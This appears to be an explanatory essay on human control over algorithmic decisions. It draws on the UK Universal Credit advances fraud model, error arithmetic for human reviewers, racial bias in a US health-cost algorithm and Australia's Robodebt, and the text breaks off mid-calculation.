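# Human Control over Algorithmic Decisions: The Data, the Evaluation of Outputs and the Final Decision

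## How an algorithmic decision is made and where people can act on it

An algorithmic decision is one about a person or a case that a computer system makes or informs with a score or recommendation. Welfare agencies use such systems to choose which claims to investigate, hospitals to look for signs of disease in scans, courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and employers to sort job applications. Some systems follow rules that programmers wrote, while others use machine learning, in which a program works out rules from records of past cases.

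Algorithmic systems make errors, and people can correct them at three points. They can control the data used to train a system and the data it processes, examine its outputs over many cases and change the system, or make the final decision in each case. The common phrase "human in the loop" covers all three. *AI under supervision* (2024), from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), applies it both to doctors who use an AI system for a first assessment of an X-ray and to the people who clean the training data for such a system. A doctor can change what happens to one patient, while the people who clean the data influence the assessment of every later X-ray but may never learn about any individual patient.

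### One application, from records to outcome

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people who have a low income or no work. New claimants can ask for an advance to cover bills until their first regular payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) provided 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025. It uses a machine learning model to look for fraud among the requests and describes the model in an official record of December 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

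The process begins with other people's earlier requests for advances, which the department used to build the model. Each record includes the characteristics of the claim and its eventual outcome. The model is a supervised binary classifier, a program that takes past cases already sorted into two classes, here fraudulent and legitimate, and finds the combinations of characteristics that best separate them.

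When a new claimant asks for an advance, the Universal Credit system passes the details of the claim to the model, which returns a score, the estimated probability that the request is fraudulent. Someone has to set a threshold for this score, and DWP staff review the requests that score above it, according to Counsel, the magazine for barristers in England and Wales. In an invented example, a request scores 0.30. An official reviews it if the threshold is 0.25, but it goes through without review if the threshold is 0.35.

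DWP describes human decision as the "ultimate safeguard" and says that the model makes no automated decisions. This is accurate for refusals, but DWP also writes of requests that are "approved automatically". For those, a low score is enough for approval unless another fraud check intervenes. Most people would not object to prompt automatic payment, but if the model misses a fraudulent request, no official reviews it at that point.

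The claimant with a score of 0.30 is referred to an official. In many other systems, the official would see the score, either alone or with a recommended decision. The department shows its officials neither. It also does not tell them that the model generated the referral, and it mixes high-risk requests with a control group. This guards against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence points against it. The referral is therefore a recommendation to check the request, not to refuse it.

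The official reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. Approved payments had a median delay of one day in 2024–25, compared with same-day payment for requests that no fraud control had flagged. If the official declines the request, the claimant can appeal or ask for another advance, and the underlying Universal Credit claim continues separately.

The department then records the decision as an outcome. When it later evaluates the model, it counts a referral as correct if the official refused payment. It may also retrain the model on more recent cases. If the new training data include that refusal as a case of fraud, the official's judgment on one claimant helps set the scores of later claimants.

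### The three stages of control

People can act at three stages of an algorithmic decision. At the *data stage*, they control what the system learns from and the records it reads about each case. At the *evaluation stage*, they examine outputs or decisions already produced, to correct them or to change the system. At the *final-decision stage*, a person called the reviewer has the power to accept, change or reject the output in an individual case before it takes effect.

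| Stage | What a person can change | How many cases the change affects | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Training cases, their labels, the characteristics the model uses; an individual's record | Every case scored after retraining; for an individual's record, the decisions that draw on it | At the next training run, or when the system next reads the record |
| Evaluation | The model, the threshold, the rules for using it; decisions already taken | All later cases, and any past ones that the organisation reopens | After the examination, which may come before release or long after a decision |
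| Final decision | The decision on the case at hand | One | Before the output takes effect |

At the data stage, the department's staff choose which past advances the model learns from, what counts as fraud among them, and which characteristics of a claim the model may use. These choices apply to every claimant, whereas correcting an error in one claimant's record, such as a wrong date of birth, can change only that person's score.

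DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), is an example of evaluation. For requests the model had scored over a year, analysts compared how often it referred different groups of claimants and how often an official then refused the payment. The model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, but officials refused referred requests at practically the same rate in both groups (a ratio of 0.97, not significantly different from 1). So non-UK nationals were also more than twice as likely as UK nationals to go through the extra check and then be approved.

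These figures do not prove that the model was wrong about nationality. Referral rates could be higher and refusal rates equal if fraudulent requests were more common among claims of that kind, and DWP points out that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances. The evidence against the model is stronger for claimants aged 55 to 65. It referred them 2.80 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, yet officials refused their referred requests 0.58 times as often. DWP judged it reasonable to keep the model running and decided to retrain it to reduce the age and nationality disparities.

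An official reviewing a single file could not have found either pattern, because each referral might look sensible on its own and the official does not know which ones came from the model. Keeping nationality out of the data would not have been enough either. The IMA (2026), which monitors EU citizens' rights in the UK, examined confidential information from the department and was satisfied that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. If that was already so in 2024–25, the disparity must have come through other characteristics correlated with nationality.

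The stages also differ greatly in how many claims they affect. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group that obtained internal documents, reports that the model scores almost a million claims a year. Retraining can change all of these scores, for better or worse. An official who approves a wrongly flagged request changes one outcome, but does so before the claimant has gone without the money for long. The official can also consider circumstances that the model has no field for.

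### Kinds of control, whatever their order in time

At the evaluation stage, people examine outputs that the system has already produced, whether or not anyone has acted on them. An official who weighs up a referred request is also evaluating something, but this belongs to the final-decision stage because the case is still pending and the official settles it.

An organisation can evaluate a system before putting it into general use. Amsterdam tested a model called Smart Check, which was meant to help caseworkers decide which applications for social assistance to investigate. The pilot ran from April to July 2023, according to the Municipality of Amsterdam. According to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the model turned 15 characteristics of an application into a risk score. The city evaluated the results at the end of the year. The model appeared to do better than the old method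 and to raise fewer false alarms, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive, according to the project's page on openresearch.amsterdam. The city thus had evidence of how the model behaved across many applications before committing to wider use, whereas the British fairness assessment reviewed a year of live decisions after they had been made.

Work at the data stage also continues after the model goes live. When the British department decides to retrain its model, its staff return to the training data, this time looking for a known fault. The three stages are kinds of control that an organisation may exercise repeatedly and in almost any order.

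An appeal belongs with evaluation, because the person hearing it examines a decision that has already taken effect, even though it concerns one person, as a final decision does. The threshold is hard to place because it is neither data nor a decision on a case. Developers who set it by looking at the scores of past cases are evaluating outputs. If they instead pick a number to match how many checks the department has staff to do each day, they are making a design choice that none of the three stages describes well.

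The stages also depend on one another. DWP can calculate how often its model is right only because officials decide the referred requests, so an official who wrongly refuses a legitimate claimant makes the model look more accurate than it is. DWP also would not learn which requests were fraudulent among those that nobody examined. To reduce this gap, it sends officials a random sample of the requests that the model rated as low risk. When it compared the model's referrals with a random sample drawn from both high-risk and low-risk requests, it found fraud 2.9 times as often among the referrals. That comparison still relies on officials' decisions about which requests were fraudulent.

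### Other ways of dividing the process

The threefold scheme sorts interventions by what they change. Others divide the process differently. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses a similar division but sorts by time. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) mentions human judgment during design, in real-time monitoring and in audits after the decision. Choosing training data and testing a model before release both fall under design in this division, although the people doing the two jobs work on different things. The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential, because a person can still step in before harm occurs. That is a good reason to care about the final decision, but the disparities in the Advances model show how much a person can miss at that point.

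An older scheme comes from research on automation in fields such as aviation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each can be automated to varying degrees. In the Advances process, the computer gathers and analyses the claim data. It also in effect selects the decision for requests below the threshold, while an official selects it for those above. Unlike the three stages, the four functions show how much of the work the machine does in each part of a decision. They are less useful for describing how the model was developed or the role of the analyst who compares a year's referrals.

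European policy documents often use the terms "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human in command". The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (2019) defines a human in the loop as someone who can intervene in every decision cycle, and a human on the loop as someone who can intervene during design and monitors the system in operation. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider effects on society, and can decide whether and when to use it. "In the loop" in this sense matches the final-decision stage fairly well, while "on the loop" combines work on the data with the evaluation of outputs.

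Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) argue in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* that EU data protection law requires a person to be involved before some decisions are made, while for others a person steps in only if the individual concerned asks. This difference matters in practice because a claimant who does not know that a computer made the decision, or who has no energy for a dispute, will not ask.

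*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates the task that people perform with an AI system from the oversight of that task, and divides oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an error in the AI-generated report on a particular patient. In the systemic layer, a designer watches for a gradual decline in the model's accuracy and eventually retrains it. The compliance layer enforces legal and contractual obligations. For instance, a hospital's compliance officer may use patients' reports to order retraining. The layers show who is responsible and on what authority they act, which the three stages do not, since the designer and the compliance officer may both demand the same change to the same model.

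Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation assigns to particular people. In the British example, the official who decides on an advance does not know that a model made the referral, and so can hardly be overseeing the model. By this definition, the official performs the task and the analysts oversee the model. The case still has a final-decision stage because the official has full power over the outcome for the claimant.

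All these schemes, except the idea of a human in command, largely take the system's existence for granted. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, start earlier, treating decision-making as a process that runs from commissioning the system, through design, training and testing, to individual decisions, their effects and any later investigation. They argue that problems often originate outside the model, for example in the purpose for which an organisation uses it. They propose keeping records at every step so that an investigator can later find out who decided what.

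Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, likewise describes decision support as a series of human choices: which decisions to use an algorithm for, how to produce its output, and what to do with the result. The last step can also fail. Meyer cites a review of studies in clinical settings in which practitioners used the available decision support on only 34.2% of the occasions when they could have. Meyer takes four rules for the first choice from research on dividing work between people and machines. The law may dictate the choice; otherwise an organisation can consider whether a person or a machine does the task better, what each arrangement costs, and what the people involved need or will accept. Cost can matter a lot, since an algorithm may process thousands of credit applications in an hour while a person needs several minutes for each.

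The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also had to decide whether to use a model. It previously required all Universal Credit claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment, where staff verified their circumstances before paying an advance. In its fairness assessment, DWP rejects doing nothing about fraud, but it also rejects checking everyone's evidence in advance because it considers this inefficient for the department and burdensome for legitimate claimants. That judgment is open to dispute. DWP estimates that it lost between nothing and £60 million to fraud and error on advances in 2024–25, so people could reasonably disagree about how much checking is worthwhile. An official who approves a referred request does not reconsider whether the model should be used, and neither does a developer who improves its training data. Evaluators can do so if they have the authority to recommend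 withdrawing the model as well as retraining it.

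## What each stage can correct, worked through with numbers

The three stages correct different kinds of errors. All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose an agency uses an algorithmic system to decide 100,000 benefit claims a year, with an error rate, e, of 5%, or 5,000 errors. Of these, 3,000 are *systematic errors*, which share a cause that affects many cases, such as training data that includes too few people with irregular earnings. The other 2,000 are *isolated errors*, which arise from the particulars of one case, such as a mistyped income.

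### Correcting the system early or late

At the data stage, staff might find the gap in the training data before the system goes live. If their correction removes 80% of the systematic errors, 600 remain. The 2,000 isolated errors also remain, because the gap didn't cause them, so the total is 2,600.

If nobody notices the problem until analysts examine the outputs after three months, the same correction achieves less. The system makes 750 systematic errors in the first quarter and another 450 over the rest of the year. With the isolated errors, the total is 3,200. If the agency reopened the early cases and corrected 80% of their systematic errors, the total would fall back to 2,600, but the claimants would still have lived with the wrong decision for some months.

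This comparison makes the data stage look more effective than it is. Staff often discover gaps in the data only by examining outputs, and correcting the data can introduce new errors. If retraining also turned 1% of the 95,000 correct outputs into wrong ones, it would add 950 errors, for a total of 3,550.

### When review reduces errors

Now suppose that the agency leaves the system as it is and has a reviewer check every output. The reviewer's *catch rate*, h, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The *wrong-override rate*, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. After review, the share of cases that end in an error is:

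e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the number of system errors that the reviewer misses, and the second is the number of errors that the reviewer adds. With h = 0.6 and f = 0.02, the reviewer corrects 3,000 of the 5,000 errors but spoils 1,900 of the 95,000 correct outputs, which leaves 3,900 errors. The added errors cancel almost two-thirds of the benefit, even though the reviewer wrongly changes only one correct output in fifty.

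A catch rate therefore means little unless we also know how many correct outputs the reviewer changes. As *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, a checker who rejected everything would detect every error. A reviewer who became more suspicious and caught 80% of the errors, but also changed 5% of the correct outputs, would leave 5,750 errors, more than the system makes alone. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats a person's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones separately from their readiness to call an output wrong.

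Review reduces errors if fewer remain afterwards than before:

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f < e

Subtracting e from both sides and rearranging gives (1 − e)f < eh, or:

h/f > (1 − e)/e

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs per wrong one, here 95,000 / 5,000 = 19. The reviewer's ratio is 0.6 / 0.02 = 30, which is greater than 19, so review helps.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves an equivalent condition, that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the system on the cases under review. The paper tests this on a program that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. The formula gave a threshold of 93.05% for the reviewer's accuracy, and in tests with reviewers of varying accuracy, review began to help somewhere between 90% and 95%. In the benefits example, decisions after review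 are 96.1% accurate, compared with 95% for the system alone.

The EDPS warns that adding a person to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes, and the inequality gives one reason. The danger disappears if reviewers never err (h = 1 and f = 0). *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes this to keep its analysis simple. Under that assumption, the only argument against reviewing everything is the cost.

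### Why a more accurate system needs a better reviewer

Suppose the agency corrects its training data and then adds the same reviewer. The system now makes 2,600 errors before review, or about 37 correct outputs for every wrong one. Because this exceeds the reviewer's ratio, which is still 30, the reviewer creates more errors (1,948) than they correct (1,560), and the total rises from 2,600 to 2,988.

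| Arrangement | Systematic errors left | Isolated errors left | Errors the reviewer adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human control | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Data correction before launch | 600 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,600 |
| Same correction after three months | 1,200 | 2,000 | 0 | 3,200 |
| Review of every case | 1,200 | 800 | 1,900 | 3,900 |
| Data correction, then review of every case | 240 | 800 | 1,948 | 2,988 |

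The reviewer is no worse than before, but the data correction nearly halved the number of errors to catch and slightly increased the number of correct outputs that could be wrongly changed. This reviewer introduces as many errors as they correct when the system errs in about 3.2% of cases. To reduce the total number of errors when the system errs in 2.6% of cases, the reviewer would have to catch more than 75% of the errors or wrongly change fewer than 1.6% of the correct outputs.

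In principle, a reviewer could avoid the harm by demanding stronger evidence before changing anything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula from signal detection theory. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the reviewer should override only when the evidence is at least (1 − e)/e times as likely to appear with a wrong output as with a correct one. This threshold is 19 before the data correction and 37 afterwards. A stricter reviewer would also catch fewer errors, so review would help less, but on average it would not make decisions worse. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that a person who weighs their own evidence and the AI's perfectly is at least as accurate as either alone. The extra errors in the example occur because the reviewer keeps the same habits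 after the system has improved.

Real reviewers may not keep the same catch rate as errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. In Dell'Acqua's model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, workers put in less effort when the AI is usually right because they gain less from careful checking. An organisation could pay reviewers to stay vigilant, but research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon indicates that the pay needed rises sharply as errors become rarer, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. If the catch rate in the example fell to 40% after the data correction, the total would be 3,508.

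Less checking can also be rational. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who chooses how many minutes to spend looking for an error in a draft. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and dealing with a missed one takes 600, checking is worthwhile only when more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that level, a worker who knows the true error rate spends less time on each draft as the AI improves, but errors still get through at the same rate of about 0.85%. A worker who overestimates the AI spends less time checking and misses more errors. The model assumes that the worker never spoils a correct draft, so it leaves out the mistakes that made review harmful in the benefits example.

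### Changing the assumptions

The arithmetic so far counts every error equally. If the system has refused a claim, a reviewer who misses an error leaves an eligible person without money, while a reviewer who wrongly overrides pays someone who does not qualify. Let M be the harm from a missed error and W the harm from a wrong override. The condition becomes:

h/f > ((1 − e)/e) × (W/M)

If a wrongful refusal is twice as harmful as a wrongful payment, the threshold for reviewing refusals after the data correction falls from 37 to 19, and the reviewer with a ratio of 30 does more good than harm. For approvals, a wrong override does the greater harm because it takes money from an eligible person, so the threshold is 75 if the error rate is the same. It would be better for the agency to have this reviewer check only refusals.

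Yu and colleagues use far more unequal weights, also illustrative. They treat missing a dangerously warm day as being as bad as having to do 100 reviews, and a false alarm as being as bad as having to do three. With these weights and a perfect reviewer, a prediction of safe water is worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a prediction of warm water when that chance exceeds 33%.

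Before the data correction, 100,000 reviews reduced the number of errors by 1,100, or one for every 91 reviews. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) compares the cost of review with the loss it prevents. By that rule, such a review is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about 91 times as much as a review.

The model also assumes that reviewers catch systematic and isolated errors equally often, which is doubtful. A mistyped income may stand out in a file, but no single file could have revealed the disparities in the Advances model. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's study of a hiring algorithm as evidence that many reviewers may be unable to detect systemic bias. If the reviewer in the example caught 60% of isolated errors but only 20% of systematic ones, review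 without data correction would leave 5,100 errors, slightly more than with no review.

The same assumption can also favour review. If a reviewer catches 90% of isolated errors and 40% of systematic ones, the overall catch rate is still 60%, and review of the uncorrected system still leaves 3,900 errors. After the data correction, however, most of the remaining errors are isolated, so the overall catch rate rises to 78% and review reduces the total from 2,600 to 2,508. Whether review does harm after a data correction therefore depends on whether the correction removes the errors that the reviewer would have missed anyway.

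Reviewers can miss systematic errors because they often read the same record as the system. If the record is out of date, both may reach the same wrong conclusion, and the reviewer may take the agreement as confirmation. Kong and colleagues call this double counting of shared evidence "correlation neglect". In their model, if a person who makes this mistake fully trusts the AI and already holds more than half of its evidence, a more capable AI can make the pair less accurate. Among the 643 people in their data who answered multiple-choice questions, however, AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, and the overlap in evidence was fairly small. People gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and the stronger of the two AI models did better alone than when paired with a person.

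The agency need not review every case. If it reviews only some, the break-even condition applies to the error rate among those cases. Suppose that after the data correction it can pick out 10,000 claims that contain half of the 2,600 errors. The break-even threshold for those claims is below 7. The reviewer corrects 780 errors and adds 174, so 1,994 remain. That is fewer than under any arrangement in the table, with a tenth of the reviews. Reviewing the other 90,000 claims as well would raise the total to 2,988.

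The result then depends on which claims the agency refers for review. If it refers those about which the system is least certain, it will miss the errors that the system makes confidently because of a systematic fault. The riskiest cases are not always the best choice either, because the reviewer may be unable to correct them. In a benchmark with room to review 20% of answers, *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) reports less remaining exposure to error when repairable errors are selected (0.716) than when the riskiest answers are selected (0.881). *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates errors in American food benefits. In its combined scheme, staff carry out ordinary reviews only on cases that the AI has not flagged. They may therefore still find an error that the AI missed, but nobody looks again at a flagged error that the first reviewer failed to correct.

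### Human involvement as a computational reduction

In the error model, review is a single decision at the end of a case. Chiodo and colleagues look at how much a person can change while the system is still working on the case. They draw on computability theory, which studies the problems that a step-by-step procedure can solve. In this theory, an oracle machine is a program that can pause, query an outside source (the oracle), and continue with the answer. Chiodo and colleagues treat the designed process as the machine and the person as the oracle. They assume only that the designers cannot predict the person's answer and have to use it, whether or not it is correct.

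Their classification depends on what they call a real query. A question to the person is a real query if the process can take different paths at that point and can still end in more than one output. The power to stop the process does not count as a real query.

| Set-up | Real queries to the person | Formal counterpart | Example with a route planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the person can only stop the process | Total function: the input alone determines the output | The driver takes the proposed route or ignores it |
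| Endpoint action | One, and the answer is the output | Many-one reduction: the machine turns the whole problem into one question | The driver chooses between the fastest route and the most fuel-efficient |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | Turing reduction: the machine asks, computes and asks again | The planner asks about times, luggage and passengers, and may end up suggesting the train |

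A reduction solves one problem by using answers to another. In the British process for Universal Credit advances, the official who decides a referred request performs an endpoint action. When the system approves a request automatically, it does not query a person.

A set-up can seem to require more of the human than it does. SCHUFA, a German company, supplies credit scores to banks, which formally decide whether to lend. If a bank accepts everyone above a certain score and rejects everyone below it, Chiodo and colleagues argue, an endpoint action has become trivial monitoring. In the error model, the bank is then a reviewer with h = 0 and f = 0, who leaves all 5,000 errors in place. Asking a person more questions does not necessarily help, because a fixed list of questions is equivalent to one long question at the end. Designers can also ask things that the machine could work out itself,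 or ignore the answers.

Chiodo and colleagues sort failures into five categories: the machine's components, the process and workflow, the interface between human and machine, the human, and outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws. Under trivial monitoring, the main dangers are that the organisation expects too much of a person who has little power, and that machine faults go unchecked. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, whose safety driver could brake or take the wheel but could not otherwise change the system's decisions. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, failed to classify her correctly, and warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down, so the human failed as well, but even an alert driver could have done little with that warning.

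With an endpoint action, the outcome depends on one judgment, so unclear outputs, a biased reviewer or too little time can each cause a failure alone. When fire broke out at Notre-Dame in Paris in 2019, the alarm system sent the monitoring office the message "fire" without an exact location. The employee on duty was on his third day in the job, and the guard he sent climbed to the wrong attic. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade.

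Involved interaction spreads the risk over many exchanges. The person may tire, biases may accumulate, roles may become unclear, and the machine may adapt to its user in unintended ways. A long series of exchanges can also hide that the person has hardly influenced the result.

Chiodo and colleagues nevertheless favour involved interaction where possible. Answering a series of questions rather than one lets the same person help to solve more problems and gives them more chances to notice a fault before the final output. This argument shows what a set-up makes possible, but not how often people's answers will be right. If a case involved ten questions, each with an independent 2% chance of an answer that spoiled a correct decision, about 18% of correct decisions would go wrong unless a later step caught the mistake. Chiodo and colleagues accept that more involvement makes the process less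 predictable, and they aim to prevent harm rather than to raise average accuracy. Their scheme also leaves out human input during training, so it covers different forms of control within a single case but not the people who correct the data.

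## Control over the data

People can control both the *training data*, the past cases a system learns from, and the *case record*, the information the organisation holds about the person it is scoring. Some systems have no training data. Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts, followed rules officials had written, so its results depended on the records and how the rules combined them.

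### Choosing what to predict

American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use algorithms to find the patients who need them most. Hospital databases do not record need directly, so developers have to choose a *target*, a recorded quantity that stands in for what they care about and that the algorithm learns to predict. The target's value in each past case is that case's *label*.

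*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product whose developer had chosen to predict the cost of a patient's care in the next year from one year's insurance claims. Cost was a reasonable choice because sicker people generally receive more care, insurers record spending well, and the programmes are partly meant to save money. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

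The researchers had unusually full access to the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, and to the patients' later health. Their data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put patients who scored above the 97th percentile forward for the programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score and counted their active chronic conditions. If the score measured need equally well in both groups, the counts should have been about the same.

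At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

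The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty in getting to appointments, mistrust of the health care system and discrimination by doctors. Because less was spent on Black patients who were equally ill, an accurate prediction of cost understated their need.

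The researchers then trained three models on the same hospital's data, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
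| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group accounted for less of the spending, so a health system that mainly wanted to find expensive patients might still prefer the model that predicts total cost. None of the models came near the 46.5% in the simulation, which could use the illnesses that patients turned out to have instead of having to predict them.

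The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million insured patients across the country. It measured 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is strong evidence that the target caused most of the disparity. The experiment did not measure how many more Black patients later got a place, or whether their health improved.

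The study also allows a comparison with control over the final decision, because doctors helped decide who joined the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from the same score bands would have given 26.9%. The doctors thus corrected at most a small part of the disparity.

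### Cases, labels and variables

Once developers have a target, they need past cases. The health algorithm learned from insurance claims, and people without insurance don't file any. Gaps like this are easy to miss because they barely affect overall accuracy. Suppose 2% of the cases in a welfare agency's data concern people with irregular earnings, and the model gets half of them wrong. Those errors lower overall accuracy by only one percentage point.

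The people in the data may also differ from those whom the system will later assess. Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, notes that an algorithm trained on one dataset may perform worse on another, so someone has to judge whether it suits a new place or population. Even a large archive may not show what would have happened if the organisation had decided a case differently, a problem known as selective labels.

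Some labels are a by-product of administration, like the medical bills. Others depend on somebody's judgment, like the refusals DWP uses to measure its Advances model. Suppose officials refuse 100 requests, 60 because the claimant lied and 40 because documents arrived late. If the department instructs them to record only "refused", a model trained on these labels will pick out both dishonest and disorganised people. It may then select claimants who struggle with paperwork for a check that requires more of it. A separate code for late documents would avoid this, but the department would have to introduce it before officials began recording the cases.

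An organisation can test its instructions by asking two people to label the same sample independently. Frequent disagreement suggests that the instructions, or the category itself, are unclear. Agreement is less informative, because both people may have followed the same bad instruction or share the same prejudice. Obermeyer and colleagues note that hiring algorithms learn from employers' decisions and supervisors' ratings, which can reflect racial and gender bias. Policing algorithms learn from recorded crime, which partly depends on how closely the police watch different groups.

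Developers also decide which variables the model may use. Removing race may achieve little, as the health algorithm shows, and can even do harm. Meyer cites research on college admissions in which including race made selection both fairer and more efficient. One possible reason is that the same figure can mean different things in different groups. A $5,000 medical bill may indicate more serious illness in a patient who has trouble getting care, and a model that predicts illness could learn this if it had data on race. A model that predicts cost could use the same data to give Black patients even lower scores. It is therefore hard to judge whether to include a variable without knowing what the model predicts.

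When the data were recorded also matters. A file of past fraud cases may contain a field that investigators filled in only after they had found the fraud. A model that uses this field will do very well in tests and badly in practice, where the field is still empty.

Someone has to decide when to refresh the training data. Wages, benefit rules and methods of fraud change, so old cases gradually become a poor guide. But the newest cases may not be settled, since a claimant refused last week may win an appeal in three months. Recent outcomes may also reflect the system's own earlier decisions, which creates a feedback loop. An agency could wait until the time for appeals has passed before adding a case, but its model would then always be some months behind.

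### Faults that appear late

Mistakes in data work often remain hidden until a system is in use. In 2021, Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google published interviews with 53 people who developed AI for high-stakes purposes in India, East and West Africa and the United States. They used the term *data cascade* for a chain of harmful effects that begins with a problem in the data and becomes visible only later. Of those interviewed, 92% reported experiencing at least one, which is not the share of systems that fail. Many also felt that their field rewarded work on models more than work on data. The interviews predate today's generative models.

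The same happened with the health algorithm. Its developer chose to predict cost at the outset, but the racial disparity was discovered only when outside researchers linked the scores to medical records. Little systematic research covers the period between such a choice and the discovery of its effects. Meyer notes that few studies follow decision-support systems into real organisations, and cites a review of hospital systems that found 1,836 papers, of which nine dealt with the cost of implementation. Without figures on that cost, a manager has little basis for deciding how much to spend on preparing the data.

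### Errors in a person's record

Even a well-trained system can reach a wrong decision if the record it uses is wrong. Agencies often assemble the case record from several databases and must first establish which entries belong together. Matching that is too loose may add another person's income to the record, while matching that is too strict leaves related entries unconnected. A claimant might report wages under a café's trading name while the tax office holds them under the owner's company name. A system that fails to connect the two may count the wages twice. Robodebt duplicated some people's earnings because employers' names did not match.

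When an entry is missing, the system can stop and refer the case to an official, ask the person, or fill the gap with an estimate. An estimate is risky when people have different reasons for not answering. Some may have something to hide, while others never received the letter. If the letter went to an outdated address, the system may treat the missing reply as a sign of agreement.

Some entries in a dataset are inferred rather than observed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes collected from inferred information because the two raise different questions about accuracy and origin. Someone can check a collected wage against a payslip, but to check an inference they have to know how the system produced it.

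Butler describes a case in which the British Home Office relied on inferences of this kind. After a television programme exposed cheating in an English-language test for student visas in 2014, the Home Office asked the test provider to find candidates who had sent someone else to sit it. The provider used voice recognition, which flagged 97% of 58,000 results. Butler calls this figure implausibly high, a problem that could not be seen in any one student's file. The Home Office still relied on the results to withdraw thousands of visas.

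### Robodebt

Australians who receive income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. Employers report wages to the tax office, sometimes only as a total for the financial year. From 2015, the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, compared the two sets of figures to find people it had overpaid. The department called the automated system the Online Compliance Intervention, but the scheme became known as Robodebt.

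The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the calculation. The system spread the income figure from the tax office evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove they had not under-reported their income, and demanded repayment if they did not.

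This could create a false debt. For example, under an invented rule, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. She truthfully reports no earnings while on benefits and correctly receives $6,500. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year.

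Average income: $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

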